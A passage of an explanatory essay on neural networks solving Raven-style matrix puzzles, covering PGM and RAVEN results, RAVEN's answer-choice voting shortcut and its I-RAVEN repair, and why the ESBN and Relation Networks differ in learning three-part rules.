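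LAMB may not be the only reason for that. To keep the weights from growing without limit, Jahrens and Martinetz also had to add a warm-up period, in which the learning rate rises gradually, and a penalty on large signals. Yang You and colleagues had concluded that Adam could not keep up with LAMB on very large batches when training the language model BERT, but Nado, Shallue and colleagues (2021), in *A Large Batch Optimizer Reality Check*, got better results with Adam at the largest batch sizes after tuning it carefully. They argue that comparing optimisers means little unless both are tuned equally thoroughly.

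How much each change contributes also depends on the order in which the changes are added. With LAMB, a single-layer network without magnitude encoding already reached 94.1%. Adding two layers lowered this to 88.6%, because accuracy on colour fell from 91.8% to 73.6%, and only magnitude encoding raised it again. Adding magnitude encoding to the single-layer network also lowered its accuracy. So a network of this kind can learn to use grey levels from ordinary pixel values, but it doesn't do so reliably.

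### Two outcomes from the same settings

Magnitude encoding was unreliable. With both optimisers, runs with identical settings ended at one of two performance levels, each about half the time. The network handled colour well at the higher level, but at the lower one it was indistinguishable from a network without magnitude encoding. Jahrens and Martinetz think this is because a single layer can easily turn the 20 numbers back into something close to the original brightness value, so the network loses the benefit of the encoding.

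The 98.0% is therefore the result of a good run. The three-layer network without magnitude encoding scored 88.6%, so someone repeating the experiment should expect about 88.6% half the time and an average of roughly 93%. This is not a serious problem for solving PGM, since the two levels are visible during training and one can start again after a bad run. But it makes small differences in the table hard to interpret, because Jahrens and Martinetz do not report how many runs each score is based on.

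Other kinds of network split in the same way. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained hundreds of small language models to add numbers, changing only the random seed, which sets the initial weights and the order of the examples. They then tested the models on numbers longer than any in training. At many model sizes, the scores formed a high cluster and a low one. Models with one layer never added the longer numbers correctly, though they were perfect on familiar lengths.

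### Unfamiliar colours and sizes

The improved network did slightly worse than WReN on the transfer splits. It scored 57.8% on interpolation, compared with WReN's 64.4%, and 14.9% on extrapolation, compared with 17.2%. Its extrapolation score is barely above the context-blind network's 14.1%. Each split has 200,000 test problems, so chance in the selection of problems cannot explain these differences, although random variation in training might. A network can therefore be nearly perfect on the neutral split without transferring better.

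This is weaker evidence about rules than it may seem, because these two splits hold out only values. Jahrens and Martinetz give no scores for the five splits that hold out combinations, triples or attributes, so they did not test their network on unseen rules in any sense.

Jahrens and Martinetz had also chosen their settings for the neutral split. They leave open whether tuning the same design on each split's validation problems would improve transfer, and they do not say which of the two performance levels their networks reached in the transfer tests.

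Jahrens and Martinetz suspect that the layers producing the embeddings had overfitted to the training pictures. Magnitude encoding might make this worse on extrapolation. It gives different greys largely separate inputs, each with its own weights, so the greys in the upper half of the scale would rely on weights that had little useful training. This is only a guess, because they did not run the transfer tests without magnitude encoding.

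In machine learning, networks that do better on familiar data usually do better on unfamiliar data too. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy on the wrong line*, show that this relationship can reverse when the data are noisy and contain many irrelevant features. PGM has irrelevant features, but two networks and two splits are far too few to establish that better neutral accuracy makes transfer worse.

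### ARNe: attention and explanation labels

A second network from this period, ARNe (Attention Relation Network), shows the gap more directly. Hahne, Lüddecke and colleagues (2019) built it by combining WReN with the Transformer, the design behind modern language models, and described it in *Attention on Abstract Visual Reasoning*. Like WReN, ARNe scores each answer choice separately, but it passes the nine panel embeddings through six layers of self-attention instead of applying a function to pairs. In each layer, every panel's embedding takes in information from the others, weighted by their computed relevance. The network then processes each updated embedding separately, adds up the results and computes the score from the sum.

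ARNe reached 88.2% on the neutral split when trained with explanation labels. The fair comparison is with the 76.9% that WReN scored with those labels, or the 79.0% that Hahne and colleagues got from their own version of WReN, rather than the 62.6% that WReN scored without them. Without explanation labels, ARNe scored 12.6%, which is chance. Jahrens and Martinetz reached 98.0% without such labels, so ARNe's failure must come from a difficulty in training it, not from a limit set by the puzzles.

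Hahne and colleagues also tested ARNe on one transfer split. They do not name it, but the WReN scores they give for comparison (93.6% on validation and 15.5% on the test) match those that Barrett and colleagues reported for extrapolation with explanations. ARNe scored 98.9% on validation and 17.8% on the test, so it had almost completely mastered the rules for the lower half of the colour and size scales but could barely apply them to the upper half. Jahrens and Martinetz give no validation scores for their transfer splits, so ARNe's result shows more clearly that a model can master familiar values without generalising to new ones.

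### Disentangled features

Steenbrugge, Leroux and colleagues (2018) tried to improve transfer itself in *Improving Generalization for Abstract Reasoning Tasks Using Disentangled Feature Representations*. They suspected WReN's embeddings were the problem. When they trained a second network to reconstruct the panels from those embeddings, the reconstructions lacked the properties that define a PGM problem.

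Steenbrugge and colleagues therefore replaced WReN's convolutional network with part of a variational autoencoder, which learns by compressing a picture into numbers (64 in this case) and redrawing the picture from them. An extra penalty encourages the numbers to be disentangled, so that each one controls a single property, such as the shape of one object. Too strong a penalty at the start made the autoencoder drop small grey objects, so they increased it gradually. They then trained the rest of WReN on these features for six passes through the data, and the whole network for two more.

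Neutral accuracy barely changed, at 64.2%. The results on three of the harder splits were:

| Split | WReN, validation | WReN, test | Disentangled, validation | Disentangled, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out triple pairs | 63.9% | 41.9% | 64.6% | 43.6% |
| Held-out attribute pairs | 46.7% | 27.2% | 70.1% | 36.8% |
| Held-out triples | 63.4% | 19.0% | 59.5% | 24.6% |

Jahrens and Martinetz describe the main result as a smaller drop in performance when training leaves out some relations. The drop from validation to test did shrink on held-out triples, from 44 points to 35. It hardly changed on triple pairs, and it grew from about 20 points to 33 on attribute pairs because the validation score rose more than the test score. Still, test accuracy improved on all three splits, which has not been shown for ARNe or the 98% network. The 24.6% on held-out triples is low enough that familiar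 triples in the same problems could account for it.

An autoencoder has to preserve the colour of shapes to redraw them, even if no training rule depends on it. Disentangled features might therefore help most when shape colour or line type is held out, but Steenbrugge and colleagues did not report results on those splits.

Even perfectly separated features may not be enough. Liang, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Compositional Generalization via Forced Rendering of Disentangled Latents*, trained networks to draw a blurred dot at a given position. The networks received the two coordinates as separate inputs, in one version as bell-shaped codes much like magnitude encoding. Training covered every horizontal and every vertical position, but left out the combinations that put the dot in the middle of the picture. When given one of those combinations, the networks drew several dots, blending training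 pictures that shared one coordinate with the target. Their later layers had mixed the two coordinates again. The networks could place dots in the middle only when Liang and colleagues changed the design or the training pictures to make the networks draw each coordinate separately.

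## RAVEN: 42,000 training problems and a shortcut in the answers

In 2019, Zhang, Gao and colleagues released RAVEN, the other well-known collection of generated matrix problems, because they doubted that PGM was varied enough to test abstract reasoning. But RAVEN had a worse fault, because a network could find most of the right answers without seeing the grid. Mitchell (2021) describes both the doubts about PGM and the discovery of RAVEN's fault in *Abstraction and Analogy-Making in Artificial Intelligence*.

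### The complaint about PGM

Mitchell quotes Zhang and colleagues, who wrote that PGM's size and limited diversity "might disguise model fitting as a misleading reasoning ability". Model fitting here means adjusting a network to the patterns in one collection of problems. A network that had learned only PGM's patterns would do well on new PGM problems but badly on puzzles from other sources.

PGM's neutral split has 1.2 million training problems but only 29 triples, so the average triple appears in at least 41,000 of them. With that many examples, a network could become good at 29 kinds of pattern and learn nothing that would help with a thirtieth. WReN's 19.0% on held-out triples suggests that this is a real problem. But that score comes from one of PGM's own splits, so researchers can use PGM to detect the problem if they look beyond the neutral score.

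### A smaller and more varied set

RAVEN has 70,000 problems. Zhang and colleagues generated them with an image grammar, a set of rules with random choices that builds each picture out of parts. Omari, McKay and Gedeon (2020), in *Analogical and Relational Reasoning with Spiking Neural Networks*, list seven layouts, with 10,000 problems each:

- a single figure in the centre of the panel
- a 2×2 grid of figures
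- a 3×3 grid of figures
- two figures side by side
- two figures one above the other
- one figure inside another
- a small grid of figures inside a larger figure

RAVEN problems have an average of 6.29 rules, whereas PGM problems have between one and four triples. RAVEN has 42,000 problems for training, 14,000 for validation and 14,000 for testing. Its entire training set is about as large as the part of PGM that uses any one triple.

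The extra variety is in the layouts and the number of rules per problem. The standard split is neutral, so even a perfect score would not show that a network can handle an unseen rule.

The next table gives the accuracy on the test problems that Omari and colleagues report. The first five networks are from the original RAVEN paper.

| Solver | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Guessing | 12.5% |
| LSTM | 13.1% |
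| WReN | 14.7% |
| CNN | 37.0% |
| ResNet-18 | 53.4% |
| ResNet-18 with dynamic residual tree | 59.6% |
| People | 84.4% |
| CoPINet | 91.4% |
| Spiking network with dynamic residual tree | 93.3% |

The people tested were college students, according to Mitchell. Zhang and colleagues' own addition, the dynamic residual tree, uses annotations of each picture's structure to arrange the network's computation as a tree. It raised the accuracy of ResNet-18, a smaller version of ResNet-50, by about 6 points but made almost no difference to WReN. CoPINet is a later network by some of the same researchers.

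WReN and ResNet-50 ranked in the opposite order on PGM, where WReN scored 62.6% and ResNet-50 scored 42.0%. On RAVEN, WReN hardly did better than guessing. Two possible reasons are RAVEN's smaller training set and the way Zhang and colleagues made the wrong answers.

### Finding the answer by majority vote

Zhang and colleagues made each of the seven wrong answers by taking the right answer and changing one of its attributes at random. Hu, Ma and colleagues noticed that this reveals the right answer. Suppose that the right answer is a medium-sized, dark grey hexagon. The eight choices might then be:

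| Choice | Shape | Size | Colour |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | square | medium | dark grey |
| B | hexagon | small | dark grey |
| C | hexagon | medium | white |
| D | triangle | medium | dark grey |
| E | hexagon | medium | dark grey |
| F | hexagon | large | dark grey |
| G | circle | medium | dark grey |
| H | hexagon | medium | black |

Five of the eight answer figures are hexagons, six are medium-sized and six are dark grey. Only choice E has all three of these most common values, and it is the right answer. Picking the most common values would give E whether the grid contained a progression, an XOR or no rule at all.

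This holds beyond the example. Suppose all eight choices are different, and n of the wrong answers change a particular attribute, such as shape. The right value of that attribute then appears 8 − n times. Each wrong value appears only once, because two wrong answers with the same changed value would be identical. The right value therefore wins the vote whenever n is 6 or less, so the vote can fail only when all seven wrong answers change the same attribute.

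A network can use this method without recognising shape, size and colour as separate attributes, by picking the choice that most resembles the others. Choice E differs from each of the other seven by one attribute, for a total of seven differences. For every other choice, the total is 11 or 12.

Hu and colleagues tested the shortcut by training a ResNet on the eight choices alone. Mitchell reports that this context-blind network reached about 90%. It beat the best network in the original RAVEN paper by 30 points and also beat the students' 84.4%, although both that network and the students could see the grid. On PGM, the context-blind network of Barrett and colleagues had reached only 22.4%, so PGM's choices reveal a little about the correct answer, but far less than RAVEN's. Mitchell notes that the PGM paper gives no details of how its eight choices were generated, which makes the source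 of that information harder to trace.

### Why the high scores are uninformative

A score is evidence of rule learning only if a network that had not learned the rules would probably have scored lower. On RAVEN, a network can reach 90% by learning the rules, by learning to vote, or by doing some of each, so we can't tell from the score which it did. The ResNet's 53.4% and the 59.6% with the dynamic residual tree are no easier to interpret, because a network that had only partly learned to vote could get the same scores.

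The shortcut also makes a network less likely to learn the rules, because training rewards it for picking the right choice, and it can do that by comparing the choices. Hill and colleagues had found something similar in their analogy task, where changing how the wrong answers were made changed what the networks learned.

WReN cannot choose an answer by majority vote because it scores each choice separately, without information about whether most of the others are hexagons. The CNN and the ResNets can compare the choices directly, which probably explains part of the reversal between PGM and RAVEN. Access to all the choices is not enough, though, since the LSTM also received them and scored 13.1%. Because WReN cannot use the shortcut, its 14.7% is a better measure of rule learning than the higher scores are, and it shows that WReN learned almost nothing about RAVEN's rules from 42,000 problems.

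Omari and colleagues' results show how far the problem spreads. Their spiking network, whose units send brief pulses as nerve cells do, scored 93.3%, and they describe this as surpassing human-level performance. They do not mention the flaw in the answers. They also report two results that would normally count as good evidence of general reasoning:

- A version without the dynamic residual tree trained only on problems with a single central figure, where it scored 86.9%. It then scored between 87% and 88% on layouts with two figures side by side, one above the other, or one inside the other. The original RAVEN network with the dynamic residual tree fell from 51.9% to between 35% and 40% in the same test.
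- The version with the dynamic residual tree reached 87.5% after training on just 658 problems.

Neither result rules out the shortcut. RAVEN makes its wrong answers the same way in all seven layouts, so a network that had learned to vote on one layout could do the same on the others. The same vote also works for every rule, so a network might learn it from few examples. The spiking network received features from a ResNet-18 instead of the pictures themselves. That ResNet-18 had trained on matrix problems with the grid and the choices stacked together, so its features may already have contained the comparison between the choices.

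None of this proves that the high-scoring networks ignored the grid. Srikanth and Rudinger (2022), in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, studied the equivalent question in a language task, judging whether a second sentence follows from a first, contradicts it or does neither. A model that saw only the second sentence got 70% right, compared with 91% for a model that saw both. Srikanth and Rudinger then rewrote the first sentence in examples that a model restricted in this way had solved, so that a different answer became correct. A model that relied on the second sentence alone would have kept giving the old answer. The full model gave the new answer in at least 76% of cases for five of the six kinds of change, and in 42% for the sixth. It had mostly learned to use the first sentence, even though it could have answered many training examples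 correctly without it.

A similar test for RAVEN would keep the eight choices but redraw the grid so that choice B is correct instead of E. A network that votes would still pick E. Without such a test, or a set of problems on which voting fails, the high scores don't show whether a network is voting.

### People can count too

The same shortcut exists in tests for people, where psychologists call it counting. *Construction and Validation of the HeiQ* (Pallentin, Danner and Rummel, 2023) cites research showing that counting the features of the choices identifies the right answer to about half the items in Raven's advanced test, without seeing the matrix. In four other matrix tests, people could solve 35% to 75% of the items by such methods, depending on the test.

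People use these methods because they take less effort than working out the rules. Pallentin and colleagues describe evidence that people with better cognitive abilities rely on them less, and that scores obtained this way are a poorer measure of ability. Some of the students who took RAVEN may also have counted, in which case even their 84.4% is not a pure measure of reasoning about the grid. The fault also matters for newer uses of the test, such as *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026), which adapts Raven's matrices for language models.

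Pallentin and colleagues designed their own test, the HeiQ, to make counting useless. In one of their items, three rules govern the answer, and the eight choices include every combination of following and breaking them. Applied to the hexagon example, this means choosing one wrong value for each attribute, say square, small and white, and showing all eight combinations:

| Choice | Shape | Size | Colour |
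|---|---|---|---|
| A | square | medium | white |
| B | hexagon | small | dark grey |
| C | square | small | white |
| D | hexagon | medium | white |
| E | hexagon | medium | dark grey |
| F | square | small | dark grey |
| G | hexagon | small | white |
| H | square | medium | dark grey |

Every value now appears four times, so the vote is tied on all three attributes. Every pair of values, such as hexagon and white, appears twice, so counting still doesn't help a solver who has worked out one of the rules. Picking the choice that most resembles the others fails too, because every choice differs from the other seven by the same total of 12 attributes.

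With this design, partial knowledge still helps by a predictable amount, because each rule a solver works out halves the number of choices left. A wrong answer also suggests which rules the solver missed. Someone who picks D, for example, has probably worked out shape and size but not colour.

Some evidence suggests that the HeiQ measures ability better. Among 72 people who took both tests, HeiQ scores correlated with better school grades at 0.49, compared with 0.38 for Raven's advanced test. But the difference is barely statistically significant, and the tests differ in more than their wrong answer choices.

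### I-RAVEN and what it can rule out

Hu and colleagues repaired RAVEN by replacing its answer choices. According to Mitchell, they used a more complex sampling method, which they said gave each problem an "unbiased answer set". They first called the new version Balanced-RAVEN and later Impartial-RAVEN, or I-RAVEN. Mitchell reports, without giving figures, that some of the networks that had done well on RAVEN did much worse on I-RAVEN. Hu and colleagues also introduced a new network that outperformed the others. Małkiński and Mańdziuk (2025) have since added two more RAVEN benchmarks, A-I-RAVEN and I-RAVEN-Mesh.

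The drop on I-RAVEN is the best evidence that the shortcut had inflated earlier results, because it shows that at least some networks relied on the old answer choices. It also means results on RAVEN and I-RAVEN are not comparable. A network that scores 80% on I-RAVEN may well have learned more about the rules than one that scores 93% on RAVEN.

A good score on I-RAVEN is still weaker evidence than it may seem. Mitchell doubts that the repaired set is free of subtler biases, and results on another dataset support this doubt. In *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) trained a small language model to pick the right answer from the choices alone. It scored 87% on HellaSwag, a multiple-choice dataset with known faults. Other researchers had extracted a corrected subset, GoldenSwag, on which language models shown only the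 choices did worse than on the original. But those models had not been trained on the choices. With such training, Chandak and colleagues' model scored 93% on GoldenSwag, higher than on HellaSwag. A repaired set therefore needs testing with a context-blind network trained on it, as Hu and colleagues' ResNet was trained on RAVEN.

If a context-blind network scores at chance, that rules out only shortcuts in the choices themselves. Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019) demonstrated this in *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines* with artificial versions of the same sentence task. In the most extreme version, each example consists of two code words, one in place of each sentence. The answer can be worked out only from both words together, so a model that sees one word can do no better than chance, but a model that sees both can get every example right without understanding any language.

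They found a milder version of this in real data. A model that saw only the second sentence scored 70.1%, and adding just the last noun of the first sentence raised its score to 74.6%, although the noun looked useless to people. In a matrix problem, a context-blind test would miss a similar shortcut that combines the choices with a small part of the grid, such as picking the choice that most resembles a neighbouring panel.

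Success without the full question does not always mean that a test is faulty. *OmniVCBench* (2026) reports that the language model GPT-5.6-sol correctly answered 34.7% of a sample of its questions about images without seeing the images, compared with 57.3% with them and 16.7% for guessing. The model may have used its knowledge of the subject. *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers* (2025) finds that language models sometimes work out what the missing question must have been, which takes skill. Neither explanation fits RAVEN well, because its puzzles need no outside knowledge and the vote gives the answer without any need to reconstruct the grid.

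## How many examples a pairwise network needs for a three-part rule

WReN's 14.7% on RAVEN suggests that a network comparing panels in pairs may learn almost nothing from 42,000 problems. But RAVEN problems have about six rules each and often several figures per panel, so it is hard to tell what the network needed more examples of. Webb, Sinha and Cohen (2020) removed most of these complications in *Emergent Symbols through Binding in External Memory*. They trained a Relation Network and six other networks on puzzles with one simple rule and one character per picture, and varied the number of characters used in training.

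### Four tasks built from 100 characters

Every picture shows one of 100 Unicode characters. The four tasks are:

- **Same/different.** The network decides whether two pictures show the same character.
- **Relational match-to-sample.** One pair of pictures is either the same or different, and the network picks which of two other pairs has the same relation.
- **Distribution-of-three.** This is PGM's consistent union in a grid of two rows. The second row contains the same three characters as the first, in any order, and the last one is missing.
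- **Identity rules.** The first row follows the pattern ABA, ABB or AAA, and the network completes the second row with the same pattern in other characters.

Guessing is right 50% of the time on the first two tasks and 25% on the others, which have four answer choices. The identity rules come from an experiment by Marcus and colleagues, in which seven-month-old infants learned patterns such as "ga ni ga" and recognised them in new syllables.

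Webb and colleagues withheld 0, 50, 85 or 95 of the 100 characters from training, and also tried 98 in the same/different task. They then tested the networks only on the withheld characters or, when they had withheld none, on new arrangements of familiar ones.

Most training sets had 10,000 problems, but far fewer are possible with only a few characters. With five characters, there were 40 training problems for same/different, 480 for match-to-sample and 360 for distribution-of-three. With two characters, there were four for same/different. Identity rules still had 8,640 with five characters, though that figure seems to count each problem once for every order of its answer choices.

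Training and test always used the same rule. Networks trained on distribution-of-three were also tested on it, and the identity-rules task used the same three patterns in training and test. These experiments therefore test whether a network can apply a known rule to new objects (the third of the six kinds of novelty), not whether it can work out a new rule.

### How the Emergent Symbol Binding Network works

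Webb and colleagues designed their own network for this kind of transfer, the Emergent Symbol Binding Network (ESBN). It has two streams, one for what the pictures look like and one for the rule, and they meet only in a memory. The memory has two columns. One holds the embeddings of the pictures so far, and the other holds a key for each, which is a list of numbers that serves as a label. The ESBN takes the pictures one at a time and does the following with each:

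1. A convolutional network, the encoder, turns the picture into an embedding, z.
2. A recurrent network, the controller, produces a new key. It does not receive the embedding.
3. The ESBN compares z with every embedding in memory by taking the dot product, which means multiplying the two lists number by number and adding up the results.
4. It retrieves the keys of the best matches, together with a value for how good each match is. The controller receives these at the next step.
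5. It stores z in memory next to its new key.

The retrieval in steps 3 and 4 is:

retrieved key = g × Σ w_i (k_i, c_i)

Here k_i is the key of the i-th stored picture. The weights w_i come from the dot products and add up to 1, with the most weight on the best match. The confidence c_i also comes from the dot product, but it is set separately for each stored picture and runs from 0 to 1. The controller sets g, which determines how much of the retrieved key is passed on.

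Suppose the first row of a distribution-of-three problem is square, circle, triangle, and the second row begins triangle, square. The ESBN stores the first three pictures with three keys, which amount to "first", "second" and "third". When the triangle appears again, its embedding matches the third stored picture, so the controller receives the key for "third". After the square it receives "first". The missing key is therefore "second", and the right answer is the choice that retrieves it. The controller never receives any information about circles or triangles, so replacing them with other characters makes no difference as long as the encoder can distinguish them. Webb, Frankland and colleagues later called this kind of separation a relational bottleneck.

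The network's learned keys fit this description. Webb and colleagues found that an ESBN trained on five characters produced nearly the same keys for the first three pictures whether the characters were familiar or new. *Symbolic Binding in Neural Networks through Factorized Memory Systems* (ICLR Blog Track, 2022) describes a retrained ESBN whose keys also seemed not to depend on the character. In *VSA-based Positional Encoding Can Replace Recurrent Networks in Emergent Symbol Binding*, Carzaniga, Hersche and colleagues go further and replace the controller with a code for each picture's place in the sequence.

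The confidence values matter when the task depends on how good a match is. In the same/different task, the memory holds only one picture when the second arrives. That picture gets all the weight whether it matches or not, so the retrieved key is the same in both cases. Without the confidence values, the ESBN scored 50% on same/different, which is chance, but did as well as it had with them on distribution-of-three and identity rules.

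The ESBN scored at least 95% on all four tasks, however many characters Webb and colleagues withheld. On distribution-of-three it reached 99.7% after training on 360 problems. In the companion paper, *A Memory-Augmented Neural Network Model of Abstract Rule Learning*, Sinha, Webb and Cohen (2020) trained on only three characters, which allow 36 problems (six orders for each row), and still got almost perfect transfer to the other 97. They had already trained the encoder on pictures of all 100 characters, though not on the puzzles.

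### The Relation Network with 10,000 and 100,000 problems

The next table compares the ESBN with the Relation Network and an LSTM, the sequence network that scored 35.8% on PGM. The columns show how many characters Webb and colleagues withheld.

| Task | Network | 0 | 50 | 85 | 95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same/different | ESBN | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| | Relation Network | 100% | 100% | 100% | 99.9% |
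| | LSTM | 100% | 100% | 96.9% | 69.4% |
| Match-to-sample | ESBN | 100% | 100% | 100% | 95.0% |
| | Relation Network | 100% | 100% | 99.5% | 79.6% |
| | LSTM | 100% | 99.8% | 94.9% | 60.7% |
| Distribution-of-three | ESBN | 98.7% | 99.0% | 99.5% | 99.7% |
| | Relation Network | 35.6% | 50.6% | 72.2% | 26.5% |
| | LSTM | 96.0% | 94.8% | 92.9% | 34.8% |

The Relation Network transferred well on the two tasks about sameness. It scored 99.9% on same/different after training on 40 problems with five characters, and fell to 66.8% only when it trained on two characters. It scored only 35.6% on distribution-of-three, even with familiar characters, and also did very poorly on identity rules with no characters withheld. Webb and colleagues trained it longer than most of the other networks, until it had learned its training problems. It had therefore fitted 10,000 examples of distribution-of-three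 without learning a rule that worked on other problems.

Oddly, the network's score on distribution-of-three doubled when 85 of the 100 characters were held out of training, probably because each set of three characters then appeared more often in training. 100 characters give 161,700 possible sets of three, so 10,000 problems cover only a small fraction of them. The remaining 15 characters give 455 sets, and each comes up about 22 times. With five characters there are only ten sets, and memorising them is probably easier than learning the rule.

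More examples helped a great deal. With 100,000 training problems instead of 10,000, the Relation Network's scores were:

| Task | Characters withheld | Accuracy with 100,000 problems |
|---|---|---|
| Distribution-of-three | 0 | 84.5% |
| Distribution-of-three | 50 | 84.6% |
| Identity rules | 0 | 89.2% |
| Identity rules | 50 | 99.7% |

Webb and colleagues could not run the comparison with 95 characters withheld, because the remaining five do not provide enough different problems. More data of the same kind therefore cannot fix the Relation Network's failure in this hardest setting.

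The averages for distribution-of-three hide large differences between networks. Each is the mean of ten trained networks, with a standard error of about 10 points. For a mean of 84.5%, that is almost the largest standard error possible unless some networks scored below chance. The 84.5% therefore almost certainly comes from about eight networks near 100% and two near 25%, rather than ten near 85%. Jahrens and Martinetz saw a similar split between good and bad runs on PGM. With 100,000 problems, a Relation Network can learn this rule almost perfectly, but it doesn't always do so.

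A pairwise network therefore needs somewhere between 10,000 and 100,000 examples to learn one three-part rule on simple pictures, if about 100 characters are used. RAVEN's training set is in that range but has to cover several rules and layouts. This makes WReN's near-chance score on RAVEN less surprising, although the puzzles differ too much for a direct comparison.

### Why three-part rules are hard to learn from pairs

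Webb and colleagues suggest that the Relation Network struggles because it is biased towards relations between two things, while distribution-of-three and identity rules involve three. They add that combining pairs can represent such a rule, but this strategy is more complex and probably takes more data to learn.

XOR, which was not among their tasks, shows the difficulty in its purest form. Take rows of three bits, in which the first two are random and the third is their XOR: 1 if they differ and 0 if they are the same. Four rows obey the rule, and four break it:

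| Rows that obey XOR | Rows that break it |
|---|---|
| 0 0 0 | 0 0 1 |
| 0 1 1 | 0 1 0 |
| 1 0 1 | 1 0 0 |
| 1 1 0 | 1 1 1 |

Any two of the three columns on the left contain 00, 01, 10 and 11, once each, and so do any two on the right. Any two of the three bits are therefore statistically independent, and no single pair gives any evidence about whether the row obeys the rule.

A Relation Network can still solve the problem, because it adds up the results for all pairs before it decides. Let the pair function g return the number of 1s in a pair. Each bit belongs to two pairs, so the sum over the three pairs is twice the number of 1s in the row:

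Σ g = (x + y) + (x + z) + (y + z) = 2(x + y + z)

Rows that obey XOR contain no 1s or two, which gives 0 or 4. Rows that break it contain one or three, which gives 2 or 6. The second function, f, has to accept totals of 0 and 4 and reject 2 and 6. (It would not be enough for g to report whether two bits match, since 000 and 111 both consist entirely of matches.)

So a Relation Network can represent XOR, but training may not find the solution easily. What g extracts from one pair doesn't improve the guess until f has learned to treat the totals in this alternating way, and f cannot learn that until g supplies suitable totals. This is consistent with WReN's results on PGM, where XOR was the hardest relation type, and with the 9 points that Jahrens and Martinetz gained on XOR by adding relational layers.

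It also disproves the claim in ICLR Blog Track that a Relation Network "cannot model ternary relations". The scores with 100,000 problems also contradict that claim.

Distribution-of-three is less extreme than XOR, because single pairs do carry evidence. In the earlier example, a solver could count how often each answer choice matches a character in the first row and subtract its matches in the second row:

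| Choice | Matches in first row | Matches in second row | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| circle | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| square | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| triangle | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| star | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The right answer always gets 1 and the others 0, so a weighted sum of comparisons between pairs is enough. The number of characters in the rule therefore can't fully explain the 35.6%.

Webb and colleagues' own control experiment supports this. They tested the Temporal Relation Network, a variant that also applies a function to sets of three pictures. With 10,000 problems and 50 characters withheld, it scored 77.5% on distribution-of-three and 43.6% on identity rules. It did better than the plain Relation Network trained on the same amount of data, but worse than the plain network trained on ten times as much. Webb and colleagues offer two reasons. The plain version compares every pair in both orders, which works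 like extra training data, and both tasks require comparing whole rows as well as the pictures within them.

The network may also have needed many examples because it received all the answer choices at once. Unlike WReN, this Relation Network took the five pictures in the grid and all four choices together, and summed the results for all 81 ordered pairs. The function g therefore had to use the position tags to keep the evidence for the four choices apart. A version that scored one choice at a time might need fewer examples, but Webb and colleagues did not try one.

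### Temporal context normalisation

All the scores above depend on a step between the encoder and the rest of the network. Webb, Dulberg and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Representations that Support Extrapolation*, had introduced it as temporal context normalisation. It rescales each number in the embeddings by comparing it with the same number for the other pictures in the problem:

new z = γ × (z − μ) / σ + β

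Here μ is the average of that number over all the pictures in one problem, and σ is its standard deviation (with a tiny constant to prevent division by zero). The network learns γ and β.

Normalisation removes absolute values and keeps relative ones. If an embedding recorded size, pictures of sizes 2, 4, 6 and 8 in a problem would have normalised values of −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34. Sizes of 12, 14, 16 and 18 would give the same four numbers, as would 20, 40, 60 and 80. A network that has learned a progression on small figures could then recognise it on large ones.

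Webb, Dulberg and colleagues tested this on analogies between squares that varied in brightness, size and position, with seven answer choices. The networks trained on small, dim squares in one corner and were tested on values outside that range, the kind of novelty on which WReN failed in PGM. Normalisation raised accuracy from 23.9% to 77.0% on the nearest range of new values, and from 16.7% to 61.6% on the furthest. It also raised the score on the extrapolation test of Hill and colleagues from 62% to 74.2%.

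The method requires knowing which pictures belong together. When Webb, Dulberg and colleagues normalised over groups of five pictures instead of four, so that each group mixed pictures from two problems, accuracy on the nearest new range fell to 41.5%.

In the experiments with characters, normalisation made a big difference even to the ESBN:

| Task | Characters withheld | ESBN with | ESBN without | Relation Network with | Relation Network without |
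|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same/different | 85 | 100% | 50.1% | 100% | 53.2% |
| Match-to-sample | 85 | 100% | 50.0% | 99.5% | 50.2% |
| Distribution-of-three | 85 | 99.5% | 92.4% | 72.2% | 25.7% |
| Distribution-of-three | 95 | 99.7% | 62.0% | 26.5% | 25.2% |

Some networks never learned their training problems without normalisation, including the ESBN on same/different. Webb and colleagues say that longer training or other settings might have helped, so the table may exaggerate the effect. Normalisation doesn't always help, either. On same/different with 95 new characters, PrediNet, another network designed for relations, scored 90.0% without normalisation and 67.2% with it.

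The formula may explain why the Relation Network did so well on same/different. With only two pictures in a problem, the average lies halfway between them. Before γ and β are applied, every number that is the same in both embeddings becomes 0, and every number that differs becomes −1 in one embedding and +1 in the other, however small the original difference was. Normalisation therefore compares the pictures before the Relation Network receives them. In match-to-sample, Webb and colleagues normalised each pair separately, with the same effect. Without normalisation, the Relation Network was close to chance on both tasks with 85 new characters, so its transfer with normalisation is weak evidence that comparing pairs produces general rules.

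### What the ESBN counts as the same

Each character in these experiments has only one picture, so any two appearances of the same character are identical in every pixel. Puebla and Bowers (2024), in *Visual Reasoning in Object-Centric Deep Neural Networks*, argue that the ESBN's success depends on this. They trained it on a same/different task with outline shapes. The ESBN learned the task quickly and transferred perfectly to 13 other sets of shapes when every shape was in the centre of its picture, but it could not learn the task when the shapes appeared at random positions.

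Puebla and Bowers then showed pairs of random noise images to the ESBNs trained on centred shapes. When the two images were identical, the networks put the probability of "same" at almost 1. Changing a single pixel in one image reduced it to almost 0. Temporal context normalisation may be part of the reason, if these networks used it as the original did, because it magnifies tiny differences.

Puebla and Bowers also found that training left the encoder unchanged and all the learning took place in the controller. This agrees with a result from Webb and colleagues, who replaced the encoder with a random, untrained one and still got 100% on distribution-of-three and identity rules. The dot product already shows which pictures match, so the ESBN only has to learn what to do with the matches. Its 360 training problems were enough for this, which is a much smaller task than learning from pixels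 what makes two objects the same.

The comparison with the Relation Network is still informative, because both networks received the same pictures and clue. But all four tasks depend on whether characters are identical, which suits the ESBN. In a progression from small to medium to large, no two pictures match, so retrieving the best match would give the controller much less information. Webb and colleagues leave open whether the strict separation of the two streams limits the rules the ESBN can learn.

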